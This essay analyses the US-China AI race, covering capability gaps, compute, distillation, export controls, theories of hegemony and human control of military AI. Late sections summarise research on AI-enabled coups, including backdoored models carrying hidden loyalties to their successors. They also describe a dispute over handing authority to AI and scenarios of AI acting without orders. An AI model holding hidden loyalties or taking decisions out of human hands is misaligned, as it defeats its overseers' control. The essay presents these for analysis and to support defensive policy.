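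Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can do. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that, by Mozilla's calculation, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would soon take the lead, but that seems unlikely if much of their progress comes from learning from closed ones.

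All these estimates start from the day a company released its model to the public. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the usual seven-month estimate, which would make the real gap about nine months. This is one analyst's guess that nobody outside the companies can check.

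A country six months behind can still do a lot of damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. American companies had better models at the time, but that didn't protect users who were still waiting for the update.

### Chips, data centers and money

Researchers usually measure AI computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". They divide the operations a chip can do per second by those of Nvidia's H100, a widely used American chip from 2022. This makes different chips comparable but ignores differences in memory and how well the chips work together.

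Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch had no official chip count, so its researchers measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. They calculated how much heat the equipment could remove, and from that how much electricity the site could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, and made two rough checks of the result using the site's electrical substation and backup generators.

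The gap between the two sites amounts to about two years of growth. The capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 14-fold gap takes about 27 months to open up, and the largest data center in August 2024 did have a capacity of about 80,000 H100-equivalents. But Horinger is only one site, and Chinese companies also rent large data centers in Southeast Asia.

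*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China had 15%. Later figures also imply a Chinese share of less than a fifth. World capacity passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total in April at 2.8 million.

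The better-known ratio of 16 to one, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), seems to compare the leading AI companies rather than the two countries. IFP puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Sixteen times that would be about 74 million, almost five times the world's total in January. The ratio between companies matters more for who builds the best model, but how widely each country can use AI depends more on the national totals.

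China is weakest in making its own chips. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that all the chips Huawei makes this year will together have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives Nvidia roughly 100 times Huawei's total computing power.

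Huawei's chips are also hard to make. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that 26% of the advanced chips from SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, work properly, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. At those rates, SMIC has to make more than three times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones.

American spending is also much larger. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on capital investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's largest. Private investment in AI companies in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The private investment figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out Chinese government funds.

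### How a follower catches up

American models are only about seven months ahead, which is a surprisingly small lead if American companies have 16 times as much compute. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculates from AI's past improvement with compute that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings. IFP attributes the six-and-a-half-month shortfall to distillation, training one model to imitate another's answers.

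Distillation works because learning from a good answer is easier than finding one. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on having models try to solve problems and learn from their successes, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by collecting the finished answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

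Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It has since made its models' reasoning harder to extract, and says early evidence suggests this has cut the amount collected by 90–99%. The company expects attackers to find ways around its defenses. Even if Anthropic can hide a model's reasoning, customers must still see the code the model writes, and a Chinese company can test that code and train on whatever works.

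Chinese companies also gain from research that Americans publish and from ideas that engineers share in conversation. By waiting a few months, they can buy training data and practice problems for much less than the first buyers paid. But American companies also learn from Chinese research, including DeepSeek's methods for using chips efficiently. Models with open weights help everyone, although many countries would struggle to run the best ones. Mozilla recommends using at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model.

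Theft could close the gap much faster. A spy who copied a model's trained parameters would have the finished model at once. The spy's country would still need enough chips to run it for millions of users. It would also fall behind again when the victim released a better model, unless the spy had also stolen the methods used to build the first one.

Researchers who change jobs take those methods with them. Several well-known scientists, including Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, have left the United States for Chinese companies. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. This is good evidence that there is no mass departure, but weaker evidence that secrets aren't leaving, since one person can carry an important idea.

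Most of these methods help a follower stay close to the leader but not overtake it. They also depend on the leader selling its models. If an American company built a model that greatly accelerated AI research and kept it for internal use, Chinese companies could not distill it. The lead could then grow just when it mattered most, though the company would give up the revenue that pays for its chips.

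### What export controls have done

The United States is trying to widen its lead by using export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips. It introduced broad controls in October 2022 and has changed them many times since. One of the biggest changes affected Nvidia's H200, which does about as many operations per second as the H100 but has more memory. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, and a rule in January 2026 let companies apply for licenses.

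According to the Federal Register, the rule let a company ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it sold for use in the United States, and required Chinese buyers to prevent unauthorized remote use. Critics thought the rule was far too generous. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. They would also have more than doubled the total that ChinaTalk estimated in April.

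Sales on that scale don't seem to have happened. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market. Chinese regulators had told new state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips, according to Reuters' sources. The American controls had given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and Beijing was apparently willing to go without some foreign chips to protect that industry.

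Meanwhile, Chinese companies used American chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented data centers abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Smuggling adds to the total. The US government says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. China's embassy called the accusations unfounded.

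On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power abroad. Suppliers now need a license to send chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more compute than about 760 H100s provide. The department had already returned, without approval, applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s to be used in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

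The new rule has large gaps. It doesn't yet cover data centers inside the United States, and it exempts chips used only to recommend content, such as videos. ChinaTalk believes that the main customer of the company running Malaysia's two largest rental sites is ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A loose reading of the exemption could therefore undo much of the rule. Enforcement is also uncertain. The Commerce and Justice Departments are investigating whether Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, diverted chips to China.

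ChinaTalk estimates that China's supply of compute for frontier training will fall a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks. A six-month delay would therefore require blocking somewhat over half of the rented compute.

A six-month delay in compute would set Chinese models back by much less than six months. IFP expects China's compute to nearly double in a year, so the delay would leave it with about 28% less than it would otherwise have had. If each doubling is worth a little over three months of model progress, the gap with American models would grow by only about a month and a half. This rough calculation suggests that losing access to American models would hurt Chinese companies more than losing rented chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that the gap could grow to nine months if the curbs on distillation hold.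 It also cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed new models because it has fewer chips.

Anthropic, which competes with these companies, calls the export controls incredibly successful. The controls have probably held back China's computing power much more than its models, which were seven months behind on average throughout the period. Chinese models might have caught up without the controls, but nobody can know whether they would have.

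### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that people who disagree about AI policy often assume different answers to three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a long time with uneven abilities? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to build the best AI, or waiting to copy it and sell it cheaply? With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

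| AI progress and copying | If China races | If China doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | An arms race in which the winner may gain a lasting lead | The United States stands alone at the top |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Superintelligence spreads quickly to many countries | The United States has a brief monopoly |
| Progress levels off, hard to copy | A long contest in innovation | A comfortable American lead |
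| Progress levels off, easy to copy | A contest to sell and spread AI | AI resembles earlier technologies such as 5G |

Chip controls could help or hurt the United States, depending on how AI and China's chip industry develop. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as the government could enforce them. If China can build good chips of its own, the controls become nearly useless. If progress levels off and copying is easy, they may hurt the United States by making it harder to sell American AI abroad before China sells its own.

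Chinese companies have copied AI models within months, but so far they haven't been able to copy the factories that make the chips. It is unclear whether they are racing for the lead. Chan told a congressional committee in April that China was emphasizing adoption partly because its access to chips and money was limited.

The three questions also affect each other. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, so a world in which China isn't racing might not last long. How hard it is to catch up also depends on how fast the leader is moving.

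### How long a lead would have to last

People who expect industry to decide which power dominates care more about wide use of AI than about having the newest model, so a gap of seven or even nine months does little to weaken their argument. The shortage of chips weakens it more, because a country needs compute to run AI as well as to train it.

A state can dominate through superintelligence only if its lead lasts longer than it takes to turn automated research into an advantage its rivals cannot reverse. With a lead of seven to nine months, an intelligence explosion would have to produce something like a disarming cyberattack within that time. Economic growth would be much too slow. Even if the US economy grew 30% a year, it would need several years to reach half of world output, and China has so far matched American models in less than a year on average.

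AI systems could take power even if no country had a lead. But a country's lead limits how long its government could pause if it were worried about safety, as Amodei's plan recognizes. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down more than its lead alone would allow, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. Qian asked several people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Without one, the government could always decide that it needs a larger lead before it can pause.

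The present gap in models fits best with the view that power will stay divided, since a country that catches up in under a year has time to respond to most new weapons. The gap in chips fits that view less well, because China might have an equally good model but run far fewer copies of it, which would matter if military strength came to depend on running millions of AI agents at once.

### What to measure next

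The new restrictions will help show how much China depends on American AI. If IFP is right, Chinese models should fall about 13 months behind once companies can no longer distill American ones. If American defenses hold through 2027 and the gap stays near seven months, Chinese research must be better than IFP assumes, and the United States will find it harder to keep a long lead. Researchers should measure the gap with private tests, since public ones seem to make the trailing country's models look better than they are.

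Anyone tracking a lead in AI should measure the difference in ability as well as the delay. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an intelligence explosion, the delay might stay at four months while the difference grew to 20 or 30 points. If the difference stays around eight points even as AI does more of the research, people who expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate will have less reason to think a small lead will grow.

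The main chip figure to watch is the split of China's compute between its own designs and American ones. IFP expects about 65% of it to run on American-designed chips in 2027. If that share fell well below half while China's total compute kept growing as fast as America's, export controls would be becoming less effective. The controls would be working if the share fell because the rental rule had cut off foreign chips and Huawei couldn't replace them.

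The most useful figure is the date on which each model first reached a given score inside its company, which only the company knows. Outsiders now see a model when its developer releases it. If the time between a model's first internal use and its release grew from two months to eight, the American lead could double without any change in the published comparisons.

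## What a dominant state would do with its capabilities

The leaders of a country with a long lead in AI might disarm their rivals, offer them a deal or leave them alone. They might also lose control of that decision to a company, a small group of officials or the AI itself.

### The choices open to a leader

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the main American choice as either seeking a unilateral advantage through a US-led project or setting up international controls that include China. A state that already had a decisive strategic advantage would have more options.

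| What the leading state does | Who would dominate |
|---|---|
| Coerces or disarms its rivals | The leading state, if it succeeds against all of them and the result lasts |
| Locks in its rule | The leading state, or whoever controls it |
| Binds itself through shared institutions | Nobody, if the institutions can really stop the leader |
| Shares the benefits | The leader if it shares only money, probably nobody if it also shares the AI and the chips |
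| Holds back | Nobody for the time being |
| Hands decisions to AI | The AI, if people can no longer take the decisions back |

To make its dominance permanent, a state would have to stop other countries from catching up. It might control the world's supply of advanced chips and inspect every large data center. It would then stay dominant even if its own technical progress stopped.

A treaty alone couldn't bind a state that could safely ignore it, but a physical arrangement might, such as dividing the computers that run the AI among several countries so that none could run it alone. Voluntary restraint is less stable, because a later government could abandon it and other countries would know that.

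Actual proposals tend to combine these choices. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would advance quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies in exchange for AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military. Leaders in Beijing would probably pay more attention to the threat than to the offer.

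### Why a leader might take power or limit itself

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, expects states to take the power they can get. He argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no world government protects states from each other, every great power has some ability to attack, and nobody can be certain of another state's intentions. A state that wants to survive should therefore become as strong as it can relative to the others.

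Mearsheimer thinks that conquering the whole world is practically impossible because sending armies across oceans is so hard. The best a great power can normally do is dominate its own region and keep rivals from dominating theirs. But he makes an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority. A state whose AI could disarm every nuclear rival would have that superiority, and his theory implies that the state would use it.

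Not all realists think seeking hegemony is wise. In *Hedging on Hegemony*, Walt (2025) argues that a Chinese bid to dominate Asia would probably fail and that Beijing would be unwise to attempt it. He expects China's neighbors to resist, with American help.

In *After Victory* (2001), a study of what the winners of major wars did with their power, G. John Ikenberry of Princeton University argues that dominant states can gain by restraint. A winner can force weaker states to obey, but this takes a lot of resources and gives them a reason to unite against it. If it accepts rules that also limit its own conduct, they have less to fear and more reason to cooperate. The rules may keep protecting the winner's interests after its power declines.

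The strength of Ikenberry's argument depends on how long the leading state expects to stay ahead. Suppose a state could gain 10 units a year by coercing others while its lead lasted, but only 2 a year afterwards, because the coerced states would resent it. By accepting shared rules, it could gain 7 a year throughout. Over 30 years, shared rules would yield 210 units. Coercion would yield 140 if the lead lasted ten years, but 260 if it lasted 25. With these invented numbers, coercion yields more if the lead lasts longer than about 19 years.

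A government that expected its lead in AI to be permanent would not need to prepare for decline. If machines did the policing, coercion would also be easier. The government might still limit itself for moral reasons, or because its citizens and allies insisted, but Ikenberry's argument that restraint is in its own interest would be much weaker.

### The nuclear monopoly and the years after 1991

The closest precedent for a sudden technological lead is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority with powers of inspection, but it would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested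 threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs gave the country's leaders less influence than one might expect. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but those planes weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. Britain and the United States kept West Berlin supplied by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

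Ikenberry can point out that the United States spent about $13 billion rebuilding western Europe and promised, through NATO, to defend countries it could have tried to coerce. A realist can reply that it lacked the means for anything more ambitious. It had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response to an attack. On this view, leaving the Soviet Union alone doesn't show much restraint, because the United States couldn't have disarmed it.

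The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. American intelligence had thought that mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. An essay for the Lowy Institute compares this with AI and argues that if American laboratories achieved superintelligence, Chinese ones could probably follow closely. The United States would then lose its monopoly on superintelligence too, unless its advantage was immediately decisive.

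After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no rival of similar strength. A draft Pentagon planning document from 1992 made preventing a new one a main aim, as Mearsheimer would expect. Officials rewrote it in milder language after newspapers published parts of it. American conduct was in some ways milder still. Military spending fell by about a third from its 1980s peak, and in 2001 the United States helped China join the World Trade Organization. Mearsheimer has since called helping China grow a terrible mistake, so in this case his theory works better as advice than as a description of what American leaders did.

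Other parts of the record fit Ikenberry's account less well. The United States bombed Serbia in 1999 and invaded Iraq in 2003 without the approval of the UN Security Council, so shared institutions restrained it only when it was willing to accept their limits. NATO's expansion fits both theories. Countries in eastern Europe asked to join, as Ikenberry would expect of an order that benefits its members, but the United States also extended its influence while Russia was too weak to stop it.

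The United States had too few bombs in the 1940s to disarm all its rivals with little loss to itself, and Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads after 1991. Neither period therefore shows what a state would do if it had that ability. But American governments sometimes passed up chances to gain power, so superior capabilities alone don't determine what a state will do.

### The war with Iran

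The United States used its military superiority against Iran in 2026 and still did not achieve its aims. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and its military budget is roughly a hundredth of America's. Gulf News' *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces began major strikes on February 28. The next day Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas shipments. Commodity ship crossings fell from about 95 a day to 10. They rose to 36 after an agreement in June, then fell to about 15 when fighting resumed in July.

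Iran could do this without defeating the US Navy, because a few attacks on tankers each week were enough to persuade many shipowners to stay away. It could make these attacks with missiles and drones launched from its own coast. About six months into the war, American forces struck roughly 100 targets linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. International Business Times Australia's *Strait Of Hormuz Remains Effectively Closed* reports that an American official said the strikes had "bought at least a month" of reduced danger to shipping. Iran responded with about 25 ballistic missiles.

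By late November, the US Navy was helping about 32 ships a day through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). About 138 vessels a day passed through in 2025, although that figure includes all kinds of traffic. Attackers had hit 17 tankers since the start of November.

The ship counts make the American effort look less successful than it was. Many ships now turn off their tracking signals, and the ships that get through include large tankers. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cites an estimate that crude oil exports through the strait recovered to about 77% of their prewar level in late September, then fell to about 60% a week later. The United States has also blockaded Iran's ports since July 14. Each side has therefore hurt the other but has not been able to impose its terms.

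Politics limited what the United States was willing to do. In October President Trump said it would not attack Iran before the November midterm elections. The United States could perhaps have reopened the Strait of Hormuz by occupying the Iranian coast, but that would have required a large invasion, which American leaders evidently didn't think the strait was worth.

The war also damaged rules that had served American interests. The Atlantic Council's *The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz is a heavy blow* argues that Iran's use of the strait as a weapon, in response to a war that violated the UN Charter, makes similar closures elsewhere more likely. This supports Ikenberry's view that a leading state harms its own interests when it ignores rules, though the harm may take years to appear.

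Better AI would have helped American forces find missile launchers hidden along the coast. If they had found launchers as fast as Iran could replace them, the strait might have reopened. The war is therefore good evidence that ordinary military superiority can fail even against a country without nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about what superintelligence could do.

### What China wants

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, makes one of the most detailed cases that China wants to displace the United States. *The long game* (Doshi, 2021) draws on a large collection of Communist Party documents, memoirs and officials' records. In his account, a hegemon controls other states through coercion, inducements and legitimacy. A rising power starts by weakening the hegemon's control over it, then builds control over its own neighbors, and eventually does both worldwide.

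Doshi thinks that changes in Beijing's view of American power explain when China moved from one stage to the next. The Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made Chinese leaders more afraid of the United States, so they worked quietly to weaken its hold over China. The 2008 financial crisis convinced them that America was declining, and they began to build their own influence in Asia. After Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Trump in 2016, they extended their ambitions to the rest of the world.

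This history is a problem for Ikenberry's argument, since American restraint in the 1990s apparently did little to reassure Beijing. But even the Chinese-led order Doshi describes would fall well short of domination. American forces would leave Japan and Korea, and China would control Taiwan and have a sphere of influence in Asia and "partial hegemony" in parts of the developing world.

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) conclude in *What Does China Want?* that China is a status quo power that cares mainly about its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. They studied how Chinese sources used three phrases, including "no intention to replace the United States", drawing on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi Jinping's speeches. They reject the common assumption that a state's aims grow with its power, because almost all of China's main concerns date back to at least the nineteenth century.

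A government planning to replace the United States would probably deny it. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article defending the study, replies that China teaches these messages in schools and Party training, so contradicting them later would be politically damaging. The damage may be modest in a country where the ruling party can rewrite the textbooks. A reader of the newsletter commented that China's official statements would look much the same whether or not it had hegemonic ambitions. If that is right, counting them provides little evidence of its ambitions.

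In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out that searching for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it attacks America. Another objection in the exchange is that China's clashes with its neighbors show it has taken greater risks as its capabilities have grown. This could be true even if its goals had never changed.

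People who believe China wants to dominate can mistakenly treat everything it does as confirmation. Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants* notes that a country may build weapons to attack, to deter an attack or to prepare for a war it hopes to avoid. It asks those who believe China seeks dominance what evidence would change their minds.

China's conduct around Taiwan and in the South China Sea is stronger evidence that it wants to lead East Asia than Kang and colleagues allow. There is much less evidence that it wants to give orders to Europe or Latin America. But all of this evidence comes from a period when China has been weaker than the United States or roughly its equal. Doshi's account implies that China would expand its aims if it had an overwhelming lead in AI, as it did after 2008 and 2016. If Kang and colleagues are right, it would settle its existing claims,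 including the one to Taiwan, and then seek little more.

### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

China's ambitions would matter less to the AI race if China weren't trying to win it. In an essay for The Wire China, written after July 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that China didn't appear to be racing toward AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that its top leaders hadn't made it a national target, and that there was no sign of investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They thought the real race was between American companies, which they said were using the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

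Transformer, an AI news publication, has traced how those companies promoted the idea. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply. Companies may believe a claim they profit from, and it may be true, but their motives are a good reason to look for independent evidence.

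Some of that evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. The AI Plus program doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the Chinese government hasn't concentrated the country's computing power, which a serious state project would probably require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also finds that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

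China's new Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, calls for exploring pathways to AGI. The Chinese term for AGI used to be easy to read as "general-purpose AI", but Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan lists it separately from general-purpose models. The Chinese company MiniMax said in February that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Companies have commercial reasons to automate their research whether or not they talk about AGI, so official documents may reveal little about how far that automation has gone.

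Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it will decide everything. Many leading Chinese scientists think AGI will need robots that learn by acting in the physical world. This approach would take longer than having AI write better AI software, but it would make good use of China's factories and reduce the country's dependence on scarce chips.

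Beijing's tone became more competitive during 2026. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground in China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The post also describes a November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

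China is clearly trying to catch up in AI, with a great deal of state support, but there is still no good evidence of a state program to build superintelligence first. If American leaders act as if China were already racing to build it, they could give China a reason to start.

Meanwhile, China is presenting itself as the country that shares AI. In July Xi launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, aimed largely at developing countries, and he later proposed an open-source zone for the BRICS group, according to *La strategia cinese per l'IA* (Miele, 2026). This resembles Ikenberry's strategy, except that China is behind. A country that is behind gives up little by sharing and may slow the leader down, so the offer is weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

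### What America wants

The American government stated its aim openly in its 2025 AI Action Plan. The first line, quoted in Transformer, describes the United States as being "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the plan also calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

The administration seems to have meant mainly commercial success by "dominance". David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. If most countries depended on American chips and software, Washington could threaten to cut them off, much as it now threatens to cut banks off from dollars. But it still couldn't settle every major question against the will of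 China and Russia.

President Trump's language has been more ambitious than his policy. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at his September summit with Xi, Trump said the United States would not put the brakes on AI and added, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot". He estimated the lead at a year or more, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months. Yet he had been willing to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which a government determined to keep China from superintelligence at all costs would probably not have done.

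American conduct outside AI is similarly mixed. The administration put tariffs on allies as well as rivals and started a war with Iran, but it made a deal when China restricted rare earths. It is willing to coerce others when it expects to win easily, and to compromise when resistance makes coercion difficult. If AI made coercion easy almost everywhere, the administration's past compromises would be a poor guide to what it would do.

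Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because AI will soon be powerful enough for the Chinese Communist Party to repress people on an unprecedented scale. An American lead has the advantage that voters can remove a president and courts can overrule one, but this is a good reason to prefer it only if those limits would survive superintelligence.

### Who inside the state would hold the power

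A country can dominate the world while most of its people have no say in how it does so. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, rulers have so far depended on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building. Members of the KGB unit chosen to lead the assault refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days. A state that used robots instead of soldiers might not face this kind of refusal.

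*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. A company executive or engineer could secretly train a model to serve his interests, and that model could pass the hidden loyalty to the models it helped to build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for hacking, persuasion and planning before anyone else had anything comparable.

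Most of these plots would require people to trust AI with much more than they do now, because a secretly loyal model can't seize a country whose army doesn't use it. But the danger could grow quickly if a military race pushed governments to put AI in charge of weapons. The three researchers recommend making AI systems refuse to help with coups, having independent auditors search for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best models. These measures would work best if governments adopted them before armies came to depend on AI, because afterwards the person in control could block them.

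Concentrating AI development in one national project would probably make such a plot easier. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios for a world with AGI and finds that the outcome depends heavily on how centralized AGI development is. Centralized development could give the United States or China a large advantage, while decentralized development could spread power among many states and private groups. *The Manhattan Trap* counts damage to liberal democracy among the main risks of a race. A single secret project might be the best way for the United States to stay ahead of China, but it might also be the easiest kind of project for one faction to capture.

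Companies can gain political power without a coup. Transformer reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund that raised more than $100 million for candidates who favor the AI industry's agenda. Several senior officials responsible for AI previously worked for or invested in companies that benefit from their policies. This is ordinary lobbying on a large scale, and voters can still reverse its results. But companies could become much harder to overrule if the government depended on their AI to function.

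China's Communist Party already controls the army, the courts and the press. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on widespread use of AI that they can monitor and steer. A Chinese leader would therefore face fewer legal obstacles to using AI to stay in power permanently. He would also have reason to worry about rivals doing the same, and Chen's September article listed threats to Communist Party rule among AI's dangers.

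### What Trump and Xi said about human control

The United States and China might at least be able to agree not to let AI make their military decisions, if neither government wants it to. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made that statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

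Trump and Xi discussed a broader commitment when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

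China's account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That covers more than weapons, but it is a proposal, whereas Bessent described a commitment the countries had already made.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and what counts as human involvement. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a list of 200 targets is involved, but the AI has made most of the decisions. A country that suspected its rival of letting AI work faster would be tempted to give its own officers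 even less time.

Bessent also said the agreement wouldn't affect the competition for AI supremacy. The agreement doesn't require either country to give up a capability, so it is a very weak example of a state binding itself. The channel for AI-related incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September may be more useful. For example, if an AI system attacked Chinese computers without American orders, American officials could tell China so before it retaliated.

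### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A state could also let AI govern because it expects better results. On November 25, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei had come to believe that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI rather than fight to keep control. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that Anthropic disputed this portrayal and said it trains its AI model, Claude, to preserve human control.

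Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against the idea. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer at the price of any say over their future was "a terrible sales pitch". Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have long claimed it makes better or faster decisions. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He also said he opposed AI companies usurping power, which would include a company that seized power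 and gave it to an AI.

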